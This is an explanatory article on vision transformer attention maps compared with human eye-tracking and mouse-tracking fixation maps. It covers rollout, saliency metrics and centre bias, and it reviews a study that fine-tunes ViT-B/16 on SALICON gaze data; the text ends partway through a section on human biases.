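# Training vision transformers to attend as people do: effects on interpretability and accuracy

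## What does "attention" mean in a vision transformer, and what does it mean in a person?

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and combines information from all of them through self-attention, which assigns a weight to each pair of patches. Researchers often turn those weights into an attention map, a heat map over the picture that is bright where the weights are large. Eye-tracking laboratories also produce heat maps, which show where people looked. The two kinds of map tend to differ, and several groups have tried to train models to make them match, partly in the hope that people could then understand the models' maps. For instance, Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, tuned Google's ViT-B/16 on maps of where people looked and reported no loss of accuracy.

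In a vision transformer, "attention" means the proportions in which the model mixes information from different parts of the picture, all computed at once, whereas in most eye-tracking work it means where the eyes are pointing, which changes a few times a second.

### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. In the model name ViT-B/16, B stands for Base, the smallest of the paper's three main sizes, and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

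The model cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 by 16 pixels in three colour channels, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear projection turns into a vector of the same length. To gather information from all the patches, the model adds a class token at the front of the list, bringing the total to 197 tokens. This extra vector starts out the same for every image. The model then adds a learned position vector to each token, because the list would not otherwise record where each patch came from.

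The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers, each with a self-attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. In self-attention, the layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the key of another by taking their dot product, and it does so for every pair:

A = softmax(q kᵀ / √D_h)

Here D_h is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in ViT-B/16, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total for its row, so the entries in each row of A are positive and sum to one. The layer then multiplies A by the values, so row *i* of A gives the proportions in which token *i* mixes the value vectors of all the tokens, including its own. A weight of 0.3 on a patch means that 30% of the mixture comes from that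 patch's value vector, but not necessarily that anything in that vector affects the final answer.

Each layer runs this computation 12 times in parallel, with different learned matrices, and each run is called a head. The layer joins the 12 results and projects them back to 768 numbers per token. It then adds this output to the token's existing numbers, which is called a skip connection (or residual connection). The feed-forward sublayer, a small two-layer network that also has a skip connection, then expands each token to 3,072 numbers and reduces it back to 768. It processes each token separately, so no information moves between patches in this step.

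After the twelfth layer, a single linear layer converts the class token's vector into one score per category, and the model predicts the category with the highest score. This step doesn't use the other 196 tokens. The whole model has 86 million parameters.

A vision transformer receives every patch at once and at the same resolution, so it has no equivalent of a glance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already spread their attention weight over most of the image, while others attend locally. They also found that the average distance over which heads attend grows with depth.

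### From weights to a map

A vision transformer with twelve layers of twelve heads each produces 144 attention matrices of 197 by 197 entries, or about 5.6 million weights, for one photograph. An attention map shows only 196 numbers, so whoever makes the map has to choose how to reduce the weights to those numbers.

In a vision transformer's last layer, a high attention weight on the top-left token doesn't necessarily mean that the top left of the image contributed much. In a twelve-layer model, eleven earlier layers have already mixed content from across the image into that token, so it no longer represents only its own patch. The obvious way to make an attention map, averaging the last layer's heads and reading off the class token's row, can therefore mislead.

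Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a way to trace the weights back to the input. They were working on text models, but the procedure carries over to patches unchanged:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix W.
2. Account for the skip connection by averaging W with the identity matrix I, which represents every token keeping its own content: A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
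3. Multiply the matrices of all layers together, each later layer on the left of the earlier ones: A₁₂ · … · A₂ · A₁.
4. Read the class token's row of the product and drop its entry for itself.

The multiplication adds up the strengths of all the routes by which content could travel from a given patch to the class token, where a route's strength is the product of the weights along it.

A model with one class token, two patches and two layers is small enough to work through by hand. Each row in the table below lists one token's attention weights on the class token, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order.

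| Token | Layer 1 attention | Layer 1 averaged with identity | Layer 2 attention | Layer 2 averaged with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | (.2, .6, .2) | (.6, .3, .1) | (.2, .2, .6) | (.6, .1, .3) |
| Patch 1 | (.1, .8, .1) | (.05, .9, .05) | (.1, .7, .2) | (.05, .85, .1) |
| Patch 2 | (.1, .3, .6) | (.05, .15, .8) | (.2, .2, .6) | (.1, .1, .8) |

To get the class token's row of the product, take its adjusted layer 2 weights and use them to mix the three adjusted rows of layer 1:

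.6 × (.6, .3, .1) + .1 × (.05, .9, .05) + .3 × (.05, .15, .8) = (.38, .315, .305)

In the last layer alone, the class token gives patch 2 a weight of .6 and patch 1 a weight of .2. Rollout puts patch 1 slightly ahead, .315 to .305. The reversal comes mostly from layer 1, where the class token received a large share of its information from patch 1, which the skip connection then carried forward. This route contributes .18 of patch 1's total. Another .045 comes through patch 2, whose token had received some information from patch 1 before the class token attended to it. A third common method, averaging the class token's raw weights over the two layers, gives each patch .4. The three methods produce different maps for the same model and image, so a claim about where the model attends is incomplete without the method used to compute the map.

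Abnar and Zuidema offered some evidence for rollout. They trained a six-layer text model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 examples, these effects had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Raw attention in the first layer, where little mixing has happened yet, did nearly as well as rollout, at 0.69. On a sentiment classifier, where the comparison was with gradients, the correlations were close to zero, at 0.09 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

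The half-and-half split assumes that the skip connection and the attention output are equally strong in every layer, whatever their actual sizes. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward sublayers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words like "influence" and "information flow" to describe only the rollout matrix, not how the model's internal states evolve. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout gives the same map whichever class gets the highest score, so it cannot separate the evidence for "dog" from the evidence for "sofa" in the same photograph. To explain a particular decision, researchers use a relevance map, which estimates from gradients (sometimes combined with attention) how much each region contributed to one chosen output.

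Knights uses rollout, stretches the 14 by 14 grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers* (Koorathota, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) instead computes a separate map for every head in every layer by averaging the weights over patches, and leaves out the class token. Figures for "agreement with human gaze" from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

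### Where a person looks

People can shift their attention without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. An eye tracker records overt attention, the kind that moves the eyes.

The eyes have to move because sharp vision covers very little of the scene. The fovea, the part of the retina that resolves fine detail, takes in about one degree of visual angle by the usual estimate, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Vision is blurrier further out, so the eyes jump from place to place and rest briefly after each jump. These rests are called fixations. Standard eye tracking finds about three of them a second, according to *TurkerGaze* (2015). Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) report in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that someone who sees a photograph for two seconds typically makes four to six fixations. A person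 takes in the picture through these few fixations in sequence, whereas a ViT processes all 196 patches twelve times.

Where people look depends on what they are doing. Most datasets use free viewing, in which people look at a picture without being given a task, because it requires the fewest extra assumptions about the viewer. Koorathota and colleagues analysed drivers' gaze in the moments before they turned left or right, using recordings from a virtual-reality city and from DR(eye)VE, a public dataset of driving on real roads. Fixations gathered around the middle of the frame, over a larger area on real roads, where drivers also had traffic and signs to watch. When fog or bad light made the scene hard to see, drivers looked at fewer places for longer.

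Comparing people with a classifier is awkward because the ViT was trained to name the object, while free viewers had no task. A person idly looking at a photograph of a dog on a beach may well spend time on the faces in the background, and there is no reason to assume those faces help anyone recognise the dog.

### How a fixation map is made

An eye tracker records a list of points where a viewer looked. To make a fixation map, researchers mark the points from all viewers on the image and blur them with a Gaussian filter. Bylinskii and colleagues follow the common practice of setting the width of the blur (its standard deviation) to one degree of visual angle, which accounts for both the size of the fovea and the error of the tracker. The blur also compensates for the limited number of viewers, so the finished map is a guess at where an unlimited number of people would have looked. The choice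 of width affects the scores. Knights uses 15 pixels on a 224-pixel image, about the width of one ViT patch.

Good eye trackers are expensive. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *SALICON*, put the price of laboratory equipment at $30,000 to $80,000 and noted that existing datasets had hundreds of images and tens of viewers, far too few for training a large model. They replaced the eye with a computer mouse. The viewer sees a photograph that is sharp only around the cursor and gets blurrier with distance, falling to half resolution at 2.5 degrees, in imitation of the retina. To see something clearly, the viewer has to move the cursor there. Software logs the movement, throws out the fastest half of the samples as the equivalent of eye jumps, and blurs the rest into a map. Since this runs in a web browser, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could do it at home, and Jiang and colleagues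 collected 60 viewers for each of 10,000 photographs from Microsoft's COCO collection. The dataset has grown since, and Knights works with 10,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. (Knights describes the data as mouse clicks, but *BubbleView* (2017), which does use clicks, lists SALICON's continuous recording as one of the differences between the two methods.)

Jiang and colleagues tested how well mouse tracking can stand in for eye tracking, using 700 images that already had eye-tracking data. Maps made from mouse movements scored about 0.86 at predicting where people looked, compared with about 0.89 for maps made from other people's eye movements, and well above the computer models of the time. The score corrects for people's tendency to look at the centre of an image. Mouse tracking did worse on cluttered scenes and tended to miss small, distant text. Jiang and colleagues concluded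 that it could replace eye tracking for evaluating models.

Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Saliency Revisited*, went over the same 700 images and were less convinced. Mouse users agreed with one another less than eye-tracked viewers did. Even 90 mouse users could not reproduce the eye-tracking maps as well as 15 eye-tracked viewers, though the comparison seems to favour the eye-tracked group because the map they are scored against includes their own fixations. Across kinds of content, the two methods showed the same broad trend, with a correlation of 0.94, but they differed in detail. Eye-tracked viewers favoured faces over moving things, while mouse users did the reverse, and eye-tracked viewers spent more of their time on text than mouse users did. *TurkerGaze* also criticises SALICON's filtering for leaving up to 100 "fixations" a second, which no eye produces. Tavakoli and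 colleagues concluded that mouse data is acceptable for training but less reliable for evaluation. Knights uses SALICON for both, so a gain in that experiment is strictly a gain in agreement with where people moved a mouse.

Nearly every dataset of this kind, whether it records eye or mouse movements, shows centre bias, the tendency of human fixations to fall near the middle of an image whatever it shows. Photographers put their subject there, the laboratory set-up encourages it, and the middle may be a good place to look from. SALICON's laboratory version also started each trial with the cursor at the image centre, although Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference between mouse and eye data in the average distance from the middle.

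### Measuring agreement

Human alignment is the measured agreement between a model's map and a human map of the same image. Knights reports five measures of it, all standard in research on predicting gaze. Here, P is the model's map, Q is the fixation map and *i* is a pixel.

- Correlation (CC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two maps, pixel by pixel: CC = cov(P, Q) / (σ(P) · σ(Q)), where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation.
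- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the model's map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages its values at the points where people fixated.
- AUC-Judd treats the model's map as a detector of fixated pixels and measures, over all possible thresholds, how well it separates them from the rest; 0.5 is chance.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly P approximates Q when both sum to one: KL = Σᵢ Qᵢ log(ε + Qᵢ / (ε + Pᵢ)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better.
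- Similarity (SIM) scales both maps to sum to one and adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so that identical maps score 1.

The numbers mean little without something to compare them with. Bylinskii and colleagues scored several reference maps on 300 photographs with eye-tracking data from 39 people each:

| Map scored against the fixation map | CC | NSS | AUC-Judd | KL (lower is better) | SIM |
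|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited number of viewers (estimated) | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 6.19 | 0.38 |
| Blob at the image centre | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.24 | 0.45 |
| Fixation map of a different image | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 6.12 | 0.34 |
| Chance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.09 | 0.33 |

The blob is the same for every photograph, yet it scores better than a real human viewer on KL and SIM and comes within 0.02 on AUC-Judd. This is partly because one viewer's map is nearly empty in many places where other people looked, and KL penalizes such gaps severely. But the blob also scores well because so many fixations really are in the middle. A model could therefore raise all five of Knights's scores by shifting weight toward the centre, without learning anything about what the picture contains. Shuffled AUC, a variant that is not among the five, guards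 against this by taking its non-fixated points from places where people looked in other images. The blob's score drops to 0.51 on this measure, which is practically chance.

### Measuring accuracy, and judging an explanation

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring class is the correct one. Four collections of test images matter here:

- ImageNet is the standard benchmark, with 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images; ViT-B/16 as Knights uses it comes already trained on ImageNet.
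- ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures after 15 kinds of artificial damage, among them noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression.
- ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that its makers selected because an older type of network, a ResNet-50, got them wrong.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects under controlled changes of viewpoint, rotation and background, and researchers usually score only the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet.

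A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its attention map is a good explanation. Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output. If a model labels a photograph "dog" and its map highlights the dog's face, most people would find the map plausible. But the map is not faithful if painting over the face leaves the model's scores unchanged and painting over the dog's lead changes the label.

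## How closely does an ordinary vision transformer's attention match where people look?

An ordinary vision transformer's attention matches human gaze better than chance, but sometimes no better than a blob in the middle of the picture does. The match depends a lot on which attention head supplies the map and whether the model learned from labelled images.

### Captioning models and 49 students

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) make the comparison with the most useful baselines in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They tracked the eyes of 49 undergraduates looking at 200 COCO photographs, each with at least one person in it. In the Social task, 27 students picked someone in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to. The other 22 did the Describe task, in which they described the whole scene. The models did the same two tasks,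 which avoids comparing a classifier with people who were given no task.

Each model had an encoder, which turned the picture into 196 vectors, one for each position, and a decoder, which wrote the caption word by word. The encoder was either ViT-B/16 or ResNet-101, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which is an older type of image model that slides small learned filters over the picture. The decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text in sequence. For every word, the decoder spread attention weights over the 196 positions, and Christian and colleagues averaged those weights over the caption. For a ViT encoder, the resulting map shows which of the ViT's outputs the decoder used, rather than the self-attention inside the ViT.

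The score is a rank correlation between the model's map and each student's fixation map, so it depends only on the order of the values, not their size. Fixation maps from two students doing the same task correlated at 0.272 (Social) and 0.248 (Describe). Christian and colleagues call this the human upper bound and give every score as a percentage of it. But a model could score above it, because one person's fixations are a patchy sample and a smooth map of where people generally look could predict a student's fixations better than another student's map does.

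| Map | Social | Describe | Social, centre removed | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT encoder, LSTM decoder | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| ViT encoder, transformer decoder | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% |
| CNN encoder, LSTM decoder | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| CNN encoder, transformer decoder | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| Average fixation map of the other 199 images | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
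| Outlines of people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |
| Blobs on faces | 87% | 79% | 67% | 54% |
| Edge strength | 67% | 80% | 53% | 66% |
| GBVS (a 2006 saliency model) | 76% | 92% | 20% | 21% |
| Molmo 7B-D (a large pretrained captioner) | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |

On the Describe task, the same type of ViT encoder scores 48% with a transformer decoder and 83% with an LSTM, but the LSTM's maps are almost flat, which makes them less useful as explanations than the score suggests. Christian and colleagues measured how widely each map spreads its weight and converted the result into an effective number of patches. The students' maps came to about 18 patches in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task. The ViT with a transformer decoder came to between 121 and 148, and the ViT with an LSTM to about 195 out of 196. Rank correlation doesn't measure this spread, so a map whose values run only from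 0.0050 to 0.0052 gets a perfect score if they are in the right order, even though it would look like a plain grey square without a contrast stretch.

The attention maps from the ViT with an LSTM also changed less between the two tasks than the students' maps did. Its average maps for the two tasks correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the students. With a transformer decoder, the correlation was 0.35, so that model's maps changed more than the students' did.

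### Why the middle of the picture scores so well

In the Describe task, the average fixation map of the other 199 images beat all four trained models, even though it contains nothing about the photograph it is scored on. The reason is centre bias, the tendency of people to look near the middle of a photograph. This leaves the border of a fixation map dark, and a measure computed over every pixel gives credit for matching that border. The outer two rings of a 14 by 14 grid hold 96 of its 196 patches, so the border is a large part of the picture.

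An experiment's design can add to the bias. In *Vision Transformer attention alignment with human visual perception in aesthetic object evaluation* (Carrasco, González-Martín and colleagues, 2025), participants stared at a red dot in the centre of the screen for five seconds before each object appeared. Every recording therefore starts in the centre, and the average gaze maps tend towards the centre too.

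To remove the bias, Christian and colleagues used a partial correlation, which measures how far two maps still agree once a third map has accounted for what it can in both:

r(M,F | C) = (r(M,F) − r(M,C) · r(F,C)) / √((1 − r(M,C)²)(1 − r(F,C)²))

For the ViT with an LSTM in the Describe task, the average correlation is 0.206 between the model's map and the fixation map, 0.41 between the model's map and the centre map, and 0.233 between the fixation map and the centre map. From these averages, the partial correlation between the model's map and the fixation map, controlling for the centre map, is about 0.125. Christian and colleagues calculated it separately for each student and image, and report 0.128.

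All four models stayed above chance after this correction, so their maps contain some information about the particular photograph, but their ranking changed. In the Describe task, the CNN with an LSTM fell from 89% to 54%, below the ViT with an LSTM, because its maps had followed the centre more closely. GBVS, which marks regions that look unlike the rest of the picture, fell from 92% to 21% because its maps were nearly the same as the centre map.

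The edge detector scored 66% in the Describe task, higher than all four models. I think this comparison is stronger evidence against the idea that captioning had taught the models where to look.

Christian and colleagues gave the baselines an advantage by blurring them to their best width. Blurring also added between 3.5 and 14.4 points to the trained models' uncorrected scores.

A simple map of image content can score well, just as a map of position can. Every photograph in the set contained a person and the Social task was about people, so plain outlines of people reached 98% of the agreement between students. A fair test of a model's attention therefore needs a centre map made from the same viewers' fixations on other images, and a simple content map suited to the pictures, such as edges or faces. It also needs a measure of how well people predict where others look, and the same blur on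 every map.

### Classifiers on birds, X-rays and faces

A classifier has no caption decoder, so its map has to come from inside the model. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained models on three kinds of picture. The models were ResNet-50, ViT-Base and Vision Mamba, which replaces a ViT's self-attention with a running summary passed along the sequence of patches. None of them was trained on gaze data.

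The human data differ a lot between the three sets. For the birds, 25 non-experts compared two similar species and then had three seconds to classify one photograph. A single radiologist read all 1,083 chest X-rays. For the faces, 20 people looked freely at 120 photographs for three seconds each.

Stefani and colleagues used relevance maps for the class each model predicted. Their method for the ViT resembles attention rollout, but it weights each layer's attention by its relevance to the predicted class and by the gradient of that class's score, and discards negative contributions. For ResNet-50 they used several methods, including Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which combine the feature maps of the last convolutional stage. The table gives test-set correlations with gaze, then Jensen–Shannon similarity, which measures overall overlap and equals 1 for identical maps.

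| Model and map | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.62 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.35 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.63 |
| ViT-Base, all layers trained | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.16 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| ViT-Base, layers frozen | 0.57 / 0.52 | −0.04 / 0.65 | 0.28 / 0.44 |
| Vision Mamba | 0.13 / 0.34 | −0.01 / 0.82 | −0.11 / 0.36 |

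The apparently strong correlation of 0.60 on birds is hard to interpret because the scores come without a centre map for comparison or a figure for agreement between viewers. Bird photographs usually have one bird somewhere near the middle, so it is unclear how much of the correlation is due to the bird rather than its central position.

ResNet-50 matches human fixations better than the ViT on birds and faces, but some of its lead may come from having smoother maps, since fixation maps are also smooth. Its maps start as a 14 by 14 grid stretched over the picture, while the ViT's start at 28 by 28 and look more speckled. In the captioning experiment, blurring each model's maps by the amount that worked best for that model shrank the CNN's lead to one or two points with an LSTM decoder. With a transformer decoder, the lead grew from 17 points to 22 in the Social task and from about 13 to 21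 in the Describe task, so smoothness can't fully explain it.

On X-rays the two measures disagree completely. Vision Mamba has the highest overlap and no correlation at all, which Stefani and colleagues take to mean that it finds the right region but gets the intensities wrong. That seems too generous, since a map spread almost evenly over the X-ray could also overlap well with a broad gaze map and correlate with nothing. The same doubt applies to their finding that freezing the ViT's layers improves its explanations. Overlap rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but correlation fell from 0.16 to slightly below zero, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 73.8%. (Across image classifiers more generally, Fel and colleagues found in 2022 that human alignment has declined as accuracy has risen.)

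### The choice of head, layer and training method

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, found a much closer match by examining attention heads individually. They trained 36 small ViTs with 4, 8 or 12 layers on the same ImageNet pictures, half with labels and half with DINO, a self-supervised method. In DINO, a student network sees small and large crops of a photograph and learns to match the output of a teacher network that sees only the large ones.

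The human data came from 104 people who had watched 77 seconds of film and television clips. Yamamoto and colleagues fed the clips to the models frame by frame and treated the point that received the most attention from the class token in each head as that head's gaze. They defined the distance between two viewers, whether people or heads, as the median distance between their gaze points across all the clips. They used these distances to place every viewer in a common space, then measured how far each head lay from the typical human.

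The five best heads of the 12-layer DINO models lay about as far out as typically developing adults (p = 0.10 for the difference, which is weak evidence that there is none). The label-trained models lay much further out, beyond even the autistic adults in the sample, whose gaze was more scattered. Because the architecture and pictures were the same, the training method must account for the gap. Google's ViT-B/16, the model that Knights tuned, also learned from labels.

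Picking the best five of 72 heads makes any model's match with human gaze look better. But the heads seem consistent. On a second set of films with 63 other viewers, their distances from human gaze correlated at 0.91 or more with the original distances for dramas. The match was worse for cartoons and worse still for nature films, which had no human characters, so the resemblance is partly due to both the heads and the viewers attending to people.

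The match also depends on depth. In the 12-layer DINO models, the typical head's attention became more similar to human gaze up to layers 8 and 9 and less similar after that. Most of the heads that matched best were in layers 9 and 10, so an attention map from the last layer would miss them.

Yamamoto and colleagues then sorted 144 heads from the best layers of the 8-layer and 12-layer DINO models by the maps they produced. Twenty-four heads peaked on faces, 92 covered whole bodies with sharp outlines, and 28 attended mainly to the background. Only the face heads resembled human gaze, though faces took up 92% of their viewing time, compared with 65% for adults. In one six-second scene of two boys talking, adults looked back and forth between them, while the face heads mostly stayed on the boy whose face was larger. The models processed single frames, so they couldn't use the movements that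 show viewers whose turn it is to speak.

Carrasco and colleagues also found large differences between heads. They showed 30 people 20 craft objects (ten woven bags and ten ginger jars) for ten seconds each, then compared the average gaze maps with the attention of the 12 heads in a DINO-trained ViT. Head 12 matched the gaze maps best, and heads 7 and 9 matched them worst. Head 9 did better on bags than on jars, while head 1 did better on jars. On bags, both human gaze and the model's attention concentrated on the buckle. On jars, people looked up and down the body, but the model's attention often fell on the lid. The width of the blur also changed every head's score.

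A researcher who tries every attention head and reports the one that best matches where people look should at least choose the head on one set of images and score it on another. Christian and colleagues did this for their transformer decoders, and the same head was best every time.

### Grouping patches instead of choosing a place

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) state their objection in their title, *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*. If the queries and keys of similar patches tend to match, the output for a patch of sky will be mixed mostly from other patches of sky. This groups related patches, but it doesn't pick out the sky, or anything else, as the place to look. Each row of the attention matrix also sums to one, so the total attention from a dull patch is the same as from an interesting one.

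According to Carrasco and colleagues, Mehrani and Tsotsos also point out that human attention relies on feedback from later stages of vision to earlier ones, whereas a ViT processes images mostly in one direction. The models Mehrani and Tsotsos tested often highlighted distractors or background, but they did not compare the models with human gaze data, and the models had learned from labels.

Yamamoto and colleagues tested DINO heads on the same issue, using artificial displays in which one item differed from the rest in colour, size, shape or orientation. People notice such an item at once, an effect called pop-out. The face heads and body heads both highlighted it. They even highlighted a square that differed from its surroundings only in the direction of its hatching, which GBVS did not. The failure to show pop-out is therefore not inherent to self-attention.

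The objection is still partly valid, because attention in the 92 body heads does look like grouping. It probably matters most for maps built from the weights between patches. Yamamoto and colleagues used only the class token's row, which compares a single query with every patch and so is closer to choosing a place. Koorathota and colleagues left the class token out, and rollout mixes both kinds of weight.

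People also group what they see into objects. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) uses features from self-supervised ViTs to model how attention spreads through an object from a starting point. In the simulations, attention spreads step by step from a central dot towards a second dot on the same object or a different one. A fixation map records where the eyes landed but not this spread, so comparing a ViT's attention with fixation maps could miss this resemblance to human vision.

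### Bright patches in empty background

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that some large ViTs attend heavily to a few patch tokens with unusually large values, often in plain background such as sky or a blank wall. They argue that the model reuses these tokens, whose own content is redundant, to store information about the whole image. When they added a few extra tokens, called registers, to store this information instead, the attention maps became much cleaner.

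Registers of this sort have to be in place when the model is trained. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large values to a small set of neurons and moved those neurons' activity to an extra, untrained token when the model runs. This cleans up an existing model's maps without retraining.

These patches can badly distort a comparison with gaze. If one patch of sky has ten times the weight of the brightest patch on the dog, rescaling the map from 0 to 1 leaves the whole dog at 0.1 or below. An outlier this large greatly affects an ordinary correlation but hardly changes a rank correlation. Darcet and colleagues did not find the problem in the original DINO models, which may be one reason DINO maps look so tidy. In a model with these patches, training on fixation maps could raise the agreement scores simply by lowering the weight of a few background patches.

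## Can a vision transformer be trained to attend as people do?

Knights trained ViT-B/16 on human fixation maps, which moved the model's attention map toward the places people look. Agreement with the human maps rose on all five standard measures, but on three further measures the model's map stayed closer to its original state than to the human maps. Knights also argues that the model acquired human biases during training, such as a preference for living things, but the evidence for this is weaker.

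### How the training worked

Knights started with two copies of the pretrained ViT-B/16. One copy, the teacher, never changes, and it also serves as the baseline in every comparison. The other copy, the student, goes through 10,000 SALICON photographs in batches of eight. After each batch, the training adjusts the student's weights to lower the sum of two penalties:

L_total = L_distill + λ · L_KL

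Minimizing L_KL moves the student's attention toward the places people looked. For each photograph, L_KL measures the KL divergence between the student's attention rollout map and the human fixation map. Suppose a picture had three patches, with human fixations split .7, .2 and .1 and the student's rollout split .4, .3 and .3. The divergence would be about .20. Moving a tenth of the total attention onto the first patch, to give .5, .25 and .25, would reduce it to about .10. Rollout only averages and multiplies attention matrices, so the training software can work backwards through all twelve layers to calculate how each trainable weight affects the map.

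The distillation loss, L_distill, protects the model's ability to classify, which L_KL does not. It is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's class-token vectors after the twelfth layer. The classifier uses only that vector, so a student that keeps it unchanged will give the same answer as the teacher. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so L_distill is zero at first and only the fixation maps, through L_KL, affect the weights. As the student's class token moves away from the teacher's, L_distill grows and pushes it back. The student can therefore best reduce the total loss by changing its attention map while keeping its output the same.

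The number λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. Knights set it to 1 as a neutral default and didn't try other values. Equal weights don't make the two penalties equally strong, though, because one is a squared distance averaged over 768 numbers and the other is a divergence between two maps. A larger λ might have produced a more humanlike map but lowered accuracy somewhat.

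Knights trained only the self-attention weights, which make up 32.7% of the model, or about 28 million parameters. The patch projection, normalisation layers, feed-forward sublayers and classifier stayed frozen. The idea is that the feed-forward sublayers hold what the model has learned about objects, while self-attention works as an adjustable filter on top of them.

In self-attention, the queries and keys determine where a token gets its information, while the value matrices and the projection that joins the heads determine what that information is. The value matrices and projection account for half of the trainable weights, so the training could change what information moves between patches as well as where it comes from.

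Every 200 steps, or 1,600 photographs, Knights checked the loss on held-out images. Training ended after three checks in a row without an improvement of at least .001, or after 20 passes through the data. Knights kept the version with the lowest loss.

The extra training might make a model's attention maps look more human regardless of what the fixation maps contained. To test this, Knights trained a third ViT-B/16 the same way but paired each photograph with the fixation map of a different one. This shuffled control was trained on the same number of human maps, with the same overall statistics, but the map for a dog on a beach might come from a photograph of a kitchen. If the tuned model behaves differently from the control, it is probably because its maps matched their photographs.

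### Agreement rose on every photograph

Knights scored the models on SALICON's 5,000 validation photographs. The tuned ViT beat both the baseline and the shuffled control on correlation, NSS, AUC-Judd, KL divergence and similarity, with p < 0.001 for every comparison. Knights plots the ViT's scores without listing them, and the p-values don't show how large the improvement was, because with 5,000 paired photographs even a tiny improvement gives a very small p-value. A version of the procedure adapted to a ResNet-50 lowered agreement.

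Correlation with the human fixation map rose on every one of the 5,000 photographs. Fixation maps vary a lot between photographs, so a model that was learning to find the particular things people look at would presumably get some photographs wrong. A change common to all of them, such as less weight along the borders, would more naturally explain the uniform rise. It can't be the whole explanation, because the control could learn about borders too and still scored lower.

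The gains also tended to be larger on photographs where people agreed less about where to look. Knights measured agreement on each photograph as the average correlation between every pair of individual maps. This score correlated at −0.55 with the tuned model's gain over the baseline. Knights suggests that the baseline already did well on photographs with an obvious thing to look at, which left less room for improvement.

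To check, Knights divided each gain by the room available:

normalised gain = (CC_tuned − CC_baseline) / (1 − CC_baseline)

A rise from .40 to .50 and a rise from .70 to .75 both give a normalised gain of .17, so gains on easy and hard photographs can be compared. Knights takes the positive normalised gains in all four quarters of the consistency range as evidence against the alternative, that training helps mainly on ambiguous pictures. But the normalised gains had to be positive, because every raw gain and every denominator was positive. Normalised gains of about the same size in all four quarters would support Knights's explanation.

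The pattern could also arise if the student had mostly learned the average fixation map for the whole dataset. When viewers disagree about a photograph, their combined map is broad and has no single peak, which probably makes it look more like that average. The student would then gain most on these photographs.

### Three human biases

Knights then compared the maps on three tendencies that psychologists have found in where people look: they favor living things, favor small objects and concentrate on a few places.

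For the first two, Knights used the object outlines that come with COCO photographs. Where objects overlapped, the shared pixels counted as part of the smaller one. Attention density is the share of the map's total weight that falls inside an outline, divided by the outline's area and multiplied by 10,000 to make the numbers readable. An even map would have a density of about .20 everywhere.

The comparison of living and non-living things used 2,619 photographs with at least one of each. Eleven COCO categories, covering people and animals, counted as animate. Knights dropped every photograph containing a television, laptop, mobile phone, teddy bear or potted plant, because screens can show faces and teddy bears have them. The size comparison used 3,068 photographs with both small and large objects.

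| Attention density | People | Baseline | Shuffled control | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate things | .45 | .33 | .34 | .36 |
| Inanimate things | .37 | .30 | .31 | .33 |
| Small objects | .37 | .26 | .28 | .30 |
| Large objects | .34 | .27 | .28 | .29 |

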